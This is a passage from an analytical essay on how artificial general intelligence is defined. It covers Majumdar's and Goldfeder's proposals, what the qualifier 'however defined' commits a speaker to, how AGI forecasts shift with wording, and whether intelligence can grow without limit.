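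Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge a brain with unlimited time or with the time it actually has, and chess shows how both sides can be right. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person with enough time and paper could do the same calculation by hand, as Hassabis's claim implies. But at one position a minute, a single second of Deep Blue's search would take about 380 years, far longer than Carlsen has to choose a move.

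Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the vast number of possible functions that human minds are specialised. Storing an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for 60 binary inputs would take about 10¹⁸ bits, or more than 140,000 terabytes. But almost all such rules are patternless and nobody needs to learn them, so being unable to memorise them hardly makes a mind specialised. Chess is better evidence of specialisation, because it has a few simple rules and machines play it far better than people do.

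They say human-centred definitions of AGI are self-contradictory because a limited range of tasks isn't "general". But "general" seldom means "universal" in ordinary English. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. They also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter don't require that, since their formula gives any agent a score, however badly it does in complex environments.

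### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

"Any task people can do" avoids the problem of choosing weights, because it requires success on every task. It is also at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, which is surprising in a paper that argues for specialisation. The paper explains that the system needn't master all the tasks at once, only be able to learn whichever one matters. It doesn't define "useful", but mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and says the choice makes little difference to its argument.

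The choice of weights affects the measurement. Suppose one system learns a mathematical skill in one day and a negotiating skill in nine, while another takes four days for each. With equal weights, the second system is faster, averaging four days while the first averages five. If mathematics has 80 per cent of the weight, the first is faster, averaging 2.6 days while the second still averages four. Measuring speed of learning instead of performance therefore does not solve the problem of A and B.

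Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialists on limited resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them, so they expect a system devoted to folding proteins to beat one that also folds laundry. This is persuasive for tasks that have nothing in common. When tasks overlap, learning one can help with others, as algebra helps with both physics and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and warn that it can hurt when they compete. How much performance a system loses by being broad therefore has to be measured by experiment and can't be derived from the no-free-lunch theorems.

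### A definition with four blanks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint of January 2026, Angshul Majumdar writes the missing choices into the definition. Instead of "*A* is an AGI", he writes

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*).

*T* is the set of tasks and *μ* is the weight given to each. (In Legg and Hutter's formula, *μ* was an environment.) Π is the measure of performance, such as the share of problems solved. *B* is the budget, which covers computing power, memory, training examples, time and the use of tools.

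A system then has to meet nine conditions. It must perform well on most of the tasks by weight, learn within a task, benefit from experience of other tasks, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals, make good use of tools, judge its own chances accurately, and respect constraints. Somebody has to choose the thresholds for each condition.

Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with the blanks left empty is undefined rather than false. His notation shows well what such claims leave out. It also makes the dispute over chess easy to state, since Hassabis's claim allows an unlimited *B* and Goldfeder and colleagues insist on a realistic one. But the notation doesn't fill in the blanks, and people who fill them in differently are talking about different things.

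Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the weights by comparing two sets of weights, each of which puts all the weight on a single task. Neither is a plausible test of general intelligence, but A and B show the same dependence with more reasonable weights. His inference that no system can be guaranteed to exceed a fixed average under every set of weights is too strong. By his own theorem, a system's lowest possible average on a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. For C that score is 0.85, so C averages at least 0.85 under every set of weights. Majumdar sensibly objects to such worst-case standards because adding one impossible task to the list would make every system fail.

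### How much small changes in the weights matter

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can stop a system from being an AGI, but this is true only if the system already fails as much as it is allowed to. Suppose a system must pass tasks that carry at least 95 per cent of the weight, and it fails tasks that carry 1 per cent. To disqualify it, somebody would have to move more than 4 per cent of the total weight onto tasks it fails. Majumdar's proof doesn't show that a smaller shift would be enough, because it works only for shifts larger than the permitted 5 per cent.

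Average scores are stable in the same way. If every score lies between 0 and 1, moving 2 per cent of the weight changes a system's average by at most 0.02. With 80 per cent of the weight on mathematics, A leads B by 0.16, and that weight would have to fall by about 23 percentage points before the two were level. With 58 per cent on mathematics, A leads by only 0.006, and reducing that weight by one percentage point puts B ahead.

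The theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar allows a system to do worse on a small share of tasks when the tasks change slightly, but then says it fails the condition if it does worse on any share at all. If the allowance is 5 per cent and the change hurts performance on 1 per cent of tasks, the system meets the condition. The theorem holds only if the allowance is zero.

The choice of weights still matters, because people often disagree widely about them. A software company might well put 80 per cent of the weight on mathematics, and a sales agency 20 per cent. Even a small change in the weights can greatly change the average if scores have no limit. If failing at one rare task does a thousand times as much harm as failing at an ordinary one, moving 0.1 per cent of the weight onto it can add as much expected harm as failing at everything else.

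### Certificates and evidence

Majumdar argues that no computer program can certify AGI, and that no system can certify itself. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, such as ever printing the number 7.

Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, but Majumdar applies it to systems that stay within a fixed budget. If a system behaves the same way each time and gets one hour for each of a million tasks, a tester can run every task and add up the weights of those the system passes. This would give an exact answer after 114 years on one computer. An exact answer may be impossible if the list of tasks is infinite, but a tester could still gather good evidence.

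Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks that the system has not seen, at random according to the stated weights, and the system passes 980. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of 20 or fewer failures would be less than one in 100,000. The tester can't be certain that the system meets the 95 per cent standard, but has excellent reason to think it does.

Majumdar seems to exclude even this with another theorem, that without some restriction on the weights, no finite sample lets a tester do better than a coin toss in the worst case. His proof doesn't establish this. He compares weights under which the system never fails with weights under which it fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If the failure rate were 6 per cent, 200 random tasks would include no failures only about four times in a million, so a tester could easily tell the two cases apart. The claim is nearly right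 for failure rates close to 5 per cent, since a sample of 1,000 tasks is little better than a coin toss for telling 4.9 per cent from 5.1.

Another of his theorems supports the use of samples. It limits the expected amount by which a system's average score on the tasks it learned from exceeds its average on all tasks. The limit depends on how much information the system has kept about those particular tasks and on how many of them there are. If that information stays the same, a hundred times as many tasks make the limit ten times smaller.

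Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own generality. That would count against a scheme in which each machine had to prove that its successor was an AGI. But a machine could test its successor on a few thousand unfamiliar tasks and keep it if it did better, much as companies now choose between versions of a model. This wouldn't require proof that the successor was an AGI, though the machine would sometimes choose wrongly and the result would depend on the tasks.

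## What "however defined" commits a speaker to

Someone who does not want to choose tasks, weights and a budget can try to cover every choice by saying that a claim about AGI holds "however defined". The phrase has no canonical source, and people express the same idea in other words. Here are six examples from company heads and researchers.

- In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, who had just made general intelligence a goal for Meta, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote him as evidence that the term lacks a precise meaning.
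- In March 2024 Jensen Huang invited people to list "every single test that you can possibly imagine". He guessed that within five years AI would do well on all of them, according to TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*
- The essay *AGI is not a milestone*, which appeared in 2025 after OpenAI released its model o3, argues that if a company declares that it has built AGI, "based on whatever definition", this is "not an actionable event".
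- In August 2025 AI Magazine (2025) quoted Sam Altman as saying that "whether you declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" matters far less than the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress.
- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats intelligence as a continuum and concludes that "we do not need to very precisely define" the scores at which AGI and superintelligence begin.
- In September 2026 Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", in remarks that the AGI Society quotes.

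None of them used the exact words "however defined", but each said something about AGI and left the definition open. By contrast, Altman wrote in a blog post earlier in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build "AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) recalls. That refers to one particular definition, though he didn't say which.

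### An "if" for every alternative

Linguists call clauses like "however you define it" unconditionals. "Whatever the weather, the match starts at three" amounts to a set of conditionals: if it rains, the match starts at three; if it snows, the match starts at three; and so on. In *(Un)conditionals* (2013), the linguist Kyle Rawlins treats the opening clause as a question, "What will the weather be?" Each possible answer becomes the "if" clause of one conditional, and the speaker asserts all the conditionals together. Since the answers cover every possibility, a listener can conclude that the match starts at three without knowing the weather.

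I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine uses an unconditional, requiring the machine to surpass "any man however clever". A machine that surpassed everyone except one mathematician would not qualify.

When speakers say "however" or "whatever", they usually exclude some possibilities without saying so. If organisers promise that a match will go ahead whatever the weather, nobody would call them liars if a hurricane stopped it. Similarly, "however defined" covers only reasonable definitions of AGI. But a speaker who can't say which definitions are reasonable can dismiss any counterexample by calling its definition unreasonable.

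A listener can ignore the clause about the weather and still have one piece of information, because the weather doesn't affect what "the match starts at three" means. The definition of AGI does affect what "AGI will arrive by 2030" means, so a listener who ignores "however defined" is left with a separate forecast for each definition, all in the same words.

### Truth on every admissible definition

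The philosopher Kit Fine worked out a theory of such cases in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). His method, called supervaluation, considers all the admissible ways of making a vague word exact. Suppose any height from 1.78 to 1.88 metres is a reasonable cut-off for "tall". "He is tall" is then true of a man of 1.95 metres on every cut-off, so it is true. For a man of 1.60 metres, it is false on every cut-off, so it is false. For a man of 1.83 metres, it is true on some cut-offs and false on others, so Fine counts it as neither true nor false.

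On Fine's theory, adding "however defined" to a claim doesn't change its truth conditions. "AGI has arrived" is already true only if it is true on every admissible definition, and the qualifier just makes that requirement explicit.

Fine also required any way of making a word exact to respect the connections between cases. No admissible cut-off for "tall" counts a man of 1.80 metres as tall but not a man of 1.85 metres. The corresponding rule for AGI would be that no admissible definition counts one system as an AGI and excludes another that does better at every task. This gives a principled reason to leave out the $100 billion profit test, since a price war could make the better system fail it while the worse one passes.

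Even without that test, published definitions vary widely. The sample collected by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues includes François Chollet's remark that we will have AGI once it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for people but hard for machines. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists several more definitions in a 2026 post. One of them, by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, requires a program that controls itself and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". If that definition counts, nobody can show that AGI has arrived "however defined" without evidence that a machine has feelings, which no benchmark provides.

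A speaker can avoid this by stating a rule for what goes on the list. Aguilera Briones used such a rule when he compared definitions. He included only those that were precise enough to show what they measure, came from a named author or organisation, and had either appeared in a journal or formal report or guided an influential organisation. He excluded contractual triggers. Other people might prefer a different rule, but any rule of this kind at least gives "however defined" a definite meaning.

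### Four things speakers may mean

In practice people often use the qualifier for something other than truth on every definition.

| Reading | What the speaker means | Evidence needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all | The claim is true on every admissible definition | A list of definitions and a check of each, or an argument that covers them all | Huang in 2024; *AGI is not a milestone* |
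| On some | The claim is true on at least one admissible definition | One named definition and evidence that the claim is true on it | Brockman |
| No difference | The conclusion is the same whichever definition is right | An argument for the conclusion that doesn't depend on the definition | Altman; *From AGI to ASI* |
| Later | Somebody will supply the definition later | None until then | Zuckerberg |

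The sorting involves some guesswork, especially for Brockman and Zuckerberg, who may simply not have had the question in mind.

Huang's 2024 guess is an unusually clear and very demanding "on all" claim, because he let his listeners choose the tests. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a test one can imagine, so a machine that fails it in March 2029 would prove him wrong. In September 2026 he said that AGI had arrived, but he can't have meant it by the same standard unless GPT-6 Astra can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

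*AGI is not a milestone* supports its "on all" claim with reasons that apply to many definitions at once, as such a claim requires: industries take years to adopt a new technology, a capable system doesn't automatically have power, and a system's effects depend on the setting in which people use it. But the essay also says that a declaration of AGI will have no implications for businesses, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was an exception when the essay appeared. A defender could answer that the essay considers only definitions based on a system's own properties, which excludes definitions based on profit. The contract's AGI clause is now apparently gone, so the claim about businesses is closer to the truth than when it was written.

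Brockman's "for me personally" suggests the "on some" reading, with his own definition as the relevant one. This kind of claim is the easiest to defend and the least informative. Toner notes that serious people said AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. If each means "on some definition", they can all be right. To learn anything from such a claim, a listener has to find out which definition the speaker has in mind, and a speaker who names the definition no longer needs the qualifier.

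### When the differences do not matter

The "no difference" reading is more useful, because a conclusion can be secure even if a term in the argument for it is poorly defined. An investor who only wants to know whether next year's models will be better than this year's can ignore the date on which somebody declares that AGI has been achieved, as Altman recommends. But the investor still needs evidence for the exponential trend, and that requires knowing what is growing. Unless Altman specifies this, he has replaced one unspecified quantity with another.

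*From AGI to ASI* makes a more careful claim of this kind. It uses AGI for a system about as intelligent as the median human and superintelligence for one that is far more capable across the board, and places both on the scale of Legg and Hutter's formal measure. A little imprecision about the cut-offs would do no more harm than imprecision about how many grains make a heap if every definition were a cut-off on that scale, but the definitions in OpenAI's charter and in Chollet's work on learning efficiency aren't, so the argument doesn't cover them.

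A simple way to check whether a conclusion depends on the word "intelligence" is to delete the word and see whether the sentence says anything different. The blogger XiXiDu proposed this test in *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology", which is the same prediction. XiXiDu concluded that the word explains nothing.

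A reader replied that "the cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast" does explain something, since the cheetah might instead have had a head start. In the same way, saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. The reply is right, and it also shows how to use the deletion test. Deleting the word often leaves the prediction intact but removes the reason for believing it. Without "superhuman intelligence", nothing in the sentence suggests that the AI could invent nanotechnology. To claim that the definition makes no difference, a speaker therefore has to delete the word from the whole argument, and not just from its last line. (The philosopher David Chalmers tries something similar when he argues for an intelligence explosion using an unspecified capacity *G*.)

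### Definitions to be supplied later

Hanna and Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, make the strongest case against leaving the definition for later. They say that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the organisations that claim to be building it, and that the vague term helps executives take billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They open with the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and was not even the goal. Nobody can show that he was wrong without a fixed definition of AGI.

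Aguilera Briones makes the related point that whoever fixes the definition also decides when people can say "we have arrived". He thinks an institution that relies on a definition should therefore ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it.

Leaving a definition for later is reasonable if the facts will settle it. People used "water" for centuries before anyone could define it, and they weren't avoiding accountability, because whoever eventually defined it would have to analyse the substance and could not choose the answer. The same defence would cover a researcher who uses "artificial general intelligence" while trying to find out what human minds have in common. Leaving the definition for later is much less reasonable when the person who promised to build such a system can choose what the term means.

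### What the readings cost

Suppose a forecaster gives "AGI will arrive by 2035" a probability of 0.7 on an easy definition, 0.4 on a moderate one and 0.1 on a hard one. The probability that it is true on all three can't exceed 0.1, because it would have to be true on the hard one. The probability that it is true on at least one can't be lower than 0.7, because being true on the easy one is enough. So the same sentence is very unlikely if it has to be true on every definition and quite likely if it only has to be true on one.

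The exact figures depend on how the definitions are related. If any machine that meets a harder definition also meets the easier ones, the probability is exactly 0.1 for "on all" and 0.7 for "on some". If the three are independent, the probabilities are 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028 for "on all" and 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.838 for "on some". The average of the three numbers, 0.4, is the chance of being right after picking one definition at random, which does not match any of the readings.

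Each definition added to the list can only lower the probability that a claim is true on all of them and raise the probability that it is true on at least one. If a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true on each of ten definitions, and these probabilities are independent, the probability that it is true on all ten is about 0.35.

Sceptics who add "however defined" also make their claims harder to support. "AGI will not have arrived by 2035, however defined" is true only if no machine meets even the easy definition by then, so the forecaster above can give it a probability of at most 0.3. And anyone who says that no current system is an AGI, however defined, has to explain why they exclude the definition used by Chen and colleagues, who say AGI is already here.

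### Each at some date, or all by one date

Claims that AGI is coming "however defined" can blur the claim that machines will meet each definition eventually with the stronger claim that they will have met all of them by a particular date. Similarly, "every guest will be here by nine" is a stronger promise than "every guest will arrive at some point". A speaker may have good reason to think that machines will eventually meet each definition without having any reason to name a date by which they will have met them all.

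If the list of definitions is finite, and machines that have met a definition continue to meet it, then there will be a date when machines meet the last definition and so have met them all. If people keep adding harder tests, that date may never come. Chollet's remark about tests amounts to saying that AGI arrives when people can no longer add to the list.

Supervaluation has the odd result that "AGI will arrive one day" can be true even if no sentence of the form "AGI arrives in [year]" is true. Suppose there are only two admissible definitions, and machines will meet one in 2028 and the other in 2032. Then "AGI will arrive one day" is true, because it is true on both definitions. But "AGI arrives in 2028" is true on only one of them, and so is "AGI arrives in 2032".

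### How far forecasts move with the definition

Forecasting surveys give an idea of how large the gap is in practice. AI Impacts, a research project, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences about two milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

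| Forecasters | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Every task | 2047 |
| | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, survey of December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

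The figures for 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which also gives a 10 per cent chance of the first milestone by 2027 and of the second by 2037. If these are treated as one person's forecasts, the chance of full automation by 2047 is between 10 and 50 per cent, or about 15 per cent if it rises evenly between the dates given for those two percentages. The chance of reaching both milestones by 2047 can't be higher than the chance of full automation, while the chance of reaching at least one is 50 per cent or more.

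AI Impacts published the newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that both dates had moved closer but were still 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the 1,580 respondents were only about 10 per cent of those invited, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

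The gap between tasks and occupations is very strange. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so full automation shouldn't come later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so individual respondents needn't have contradicted themselves. According to a passage from the survey's report that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*, the difference would seem to be an effect of the wording if the two terms refer to the same event. Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents expected people to keep machines out of at least a few jobs. That could explain the answers, but the question is whether machines *could* be built to do the work, not whether people would allow them to do it.

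So the 56-year gap may mostly show how much an expert's forecast depends on the wording the expert reads. It doesn't measure a difference between two carefully understood definitions. Even so, a forecast that moves by half a century when the wording changes does not hold for AGI "however defined".

Reports of the surveys add to the confusion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the tasks figure has appeared far more widely than the occupations figure, and proposes a single estimate that combines them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That standard is much lower than the survey's own. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used it under the same name in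 an earlier survey.

The forecasts for the two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are only about four years apart. "Weakly general AI" has to pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car. These criteria are far more specific than "every occupation", so forecasters have less room to imagine different things.

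The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel including AI scientists, economists and people with a strong forecasting record. Its dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent, so the date with an even chance is later than the one in the table.

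Comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a pair, because the forecasters and survey dates differ as well as the definitions. People also disagree when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said that it already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The online poll was small, and "a wide range" leaves some room for interpretation, but definitions are unlikely to account for all of the disagreement.

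### When the qualifier is justified

A speaker can justifiably say "however defined" after checking the claim against each definition on a stated list. A pocket calculator, for example, is clearly not an AGI, whether AGI is defined by breadth, mental profile, learning efficiency or paid work. The claim that GPT-5 was not an AGI holds under some definitions, but the economic one does not settle it.

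Evidence for one definition is sometimes enough to cover others. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet the definitions in OpenAI's charter and of DeepMind's "Competent" level, so evidence that such a machine will exist by a given date covers those too. But it might not learn as efficiently as a person, and it might have no feelings, so it could fail definitions that require either. A speaker who relies on the most demanding definition therefore has to show that any machine meeting it would also meet the others.

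A comparison can also hold under every definition if one model dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on some. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities of an educated adult, so it ranks higher "however we weight them", though this doesn't show whether either model had reached a threshold.

The qualifier "however defined" was fairly harmless when AGI was very far off. Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions hardly mattered then, but that the details become relevant as AGI gets closer. Toner adds that if machines had improved evenly, like a child going through school, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead they have become very good at some things while remaining poor at others, and the best of them now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She thinks superintelligence is still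 far enough away for the term to be useful as a rough direction, though one of her readers expects it to run into the same problem as "AGI".

When people predict what happens next, Toner would rather they name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that does all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For policy, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly recommends watching for expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, because a system could threaten national security and still not count as an AGI if it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

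## Whether intelligence can increase without limit

"However defined" promises most when someone attaches it to the claim that machine intelligence can grow without limit. That claim can mean at least four things:

- For every possible system, there could be a more intelligent one.
- Whatever number anyone names, some possible system would score above it.
- There is a limit, but it lies far above human intelligence.
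- Machines will not run into a limit in practice, whether or not one exists.

These claims are easy to confuse but largely independent. There is a best possible way to play chess, but perhaps no machine will ever find it. Machines could also improve forever while approaching a limit just above the human level, so endless improvement would not by itself produce superintelligence.

### Improving for ever without reaching 1

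Suppose a machine gets *x* tasks right, on average, for each one it gets wrong. Its success rate is then *x*/(1 + *x*).

| Tasks completed per mistake (*x*) | Success rate (*x*/(1 + *x*)) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% |

The two columns rank all machines in the same order, but *x* can exceed any number, while *x*/(1 + *x*) never reaches 1, or 100 per cent. The choice of column therefore determines whether scores "grow beyond every number", but not whether there is a best machine, because that depends only on the order.

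The model behind chess ratings uses this formula. A player who is *x* times as strong as an opponent has an expected score of *x*/(1 + *x*). The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, so a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means exponentially in strength. Their expected score against any fixed opponent has flattened out towards 100 per cent, so the same improvement can be linear, exponential or flattening, depending on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same structure, since its capability number has no maximum but the benchmark scores it predicts can't exceed 100 per cent.

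If the machine in the table stopped making mistakes, *x* would become infinite and the success rate would be 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one. He thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is somewhat like this. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's benchmark, but it might still be uncreative or unable to learn on the job.

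Temperature had the same ambiguity. William Thomson's first absolute scale, of 1848, put absolute zero at negative infinity, and the one he adopted later put it at 0. Both scales rank bodies in the same order. The theory of heat helped Thomson choose between them, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

### Which definitions have a maximum

Percentage scores have an upper limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so later models can improve on it by at most 0.1 percentage points. A defender of unlimited intelligence can fairly answer that a test's maximum score doesn't limit intelligence, just as a 30-centimetre ruler doesn't limit how long things can be. The same answer applies to the definition based on ten abilities, where 100 points represent the level of a well-educated adult, not the most that any mind could do.

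Definitions that compare machines with people have a different sort of ceiling. DeepMind's highest level is "better than everyone", and a system that has reached it can't rise further, however much it improves. The comparison also shifts as people get better tools. *From AGI to ASI* notes that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. To prevent this, the paper compares superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. This keeps the standard fixed, but it is still a threshold, so it doesn't measure how far a system improves after passing it.

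Learning efficiency has a maximum too, if it is measured by counting actions, as in ARC-AGI-3. If people need 40 actions to finish a level and the shortest solution takes 10, no system can be more than four times as efficient as people on that level.

### AIXI and perfect play

Universal intelligence, the formal measure that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, is a harder case for the defender, because its ceiling doesn't come from a short test. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from each environment at 1, and the environments' weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. They also identify the highest-scoring agent, AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

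Legg and Hutter cap the rewards so that the totals stay finite. Setting the cap at 1 is a convention, and 1,000 would have worked as well, but changing the cap wouldn't put any agent above AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but better and better programs can approach its score. A more intelligent program is therefore always possible, even though no program can score above 1. This is the case shown in the right-hand column of the table.

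The claim that intelligence can increase without limit holds only if programs can be arbitrarily large and slow. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter deliberately left time and memory out of their definition. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest intelligence score, whichever scale is used.

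Even if intelligence has a ceiling, that doesn't determine which agents are near it. Leike and Hutter, who showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum under a different reference machine, also consider agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. For these they construct a reference machine that randomly scrambles the agent's actions, so its choices don't affect its expected reward. Every agent then ties for the top score, including one that does nothing. They admit that this machine is unnatural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without the preference for simplicity there is no particular reason to rank AIXI highest.

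Performance in a game has a ceiling that doesn't depend on any of this. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. An optimal strategy is easy to learn, and nobody there can behave more intelligently than a player who uses it, so faster computers would not produce an intelligence explosion. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

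Perfect play also caps chess ratings, although the Elo formula has no maximum. A program that moves at random has a minute chance of choosing a perfect move every time, so even a perfect player would sometimes fail to beat it. The perfect player's expected score is therefore below 100 per cent, which makes its rating finite.

### Deutsch's universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people already have the greatest possible range of understanding, so they could grasp any idea that an AGI could. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that a brain can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People could overcome those limits, he said, by adding the same hardware that an AGI would use.

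Deutsch expects AI to arrive in "a jump to universality", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He thinks a machine can get better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking. According to a Cambridge University summary of his talk with Clifford Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He believes that *knowledge* can grow for ever, as the title of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* suggests, but that a mind either has the capacity to create it or doesn't.

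Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults in a literacy survey couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether those adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in people with brain damage, the difference lies in what people have learned and want to learn. Patel also doubted that anyone could easily increase a brain's speed and memory. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that true universality requires infinite memory, so any finite mind is limited in the ideas it can hold.

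The reader is right about finite minds, and Deutsch partly concedes the point by making an exception for speed and memory. The exception is large, because a machine with exactly our range that thought a million times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours and probably count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. Deutsch's view is an argument against unlimited intelligence, but it rules out superintelligence only if people upgrade their own speed and memory in time to keep up with such machines.

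### The claim on all definitions

"Intelligence, however defined, can grow without limit" is false if "however defined" means on every admissible definition. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, alone refutes the version that says intelligence can exceed every number. A defender could exclude percentage scores as mere tests, and perhaps Deutsch's view as eccentric, but could hardly exclude universal intelligence, since Legg also proposed the name "artificial general intelligence".

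Intelligence can increase without limit on some definitions, such as the number of tasks completed per mistake, but this shows little because it depends on the choice of scale. If a ranking has no best system, we can usually score it with numbers that grow past every bound or with numbers that stay below 1.

The claim that any limit is far above human ability is more useful, and premise 4 of the argument for unlimited intelligence requires nothing stronger. This claim is also false on some definitions, since people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and already have the greatest possible range of understanding, as Deutsch defines it. But it doesn't require intelligence to be unlimited, and evidence can count for or against it once a definition is stated.

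### How much has to be fixed

Whether an undefined quantity can grow without limit depends on how much of the definition is missing. Without an agreed way to rank systems by intelligence, "more intelligent" has no meaning, so it is also meaningless to say that systems can keep getting more intelligent.

A ranking is enough to define "more intelligent". It is also enough to define the claim that there is no most intelligent system, which means only that every system has another above it. But it doesn't define "a thousand times more intelligent". A machine with *x* = 999 scores 999 times as high as one with *x* = 1 on one scale and only about twice as high on the other, though both scales rank the machines in the same order. Anyone who says "a thousand times" or "beyond every number" therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale.

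Improvement can also be defined by dominance, but this leaves many pairs unranked, and machines can improve endlessly in this sense without overtaking anyone. Suppose a person scores 60 in mathematics and 60 in negotiation, and a machine scores 70 and 40. Each successor scores higher in mathematics than the one before, on a test with no top score, but stays at 40 in negotiation. Each machine then dominates its predecessor, however long the series continues, but none dominates the person because they all score lower in negotiation.

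### Kelly's objection and a reply

In his *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects machines to be similarly varied, with new kinds of thinking that are different from human thinking but not superior to it.

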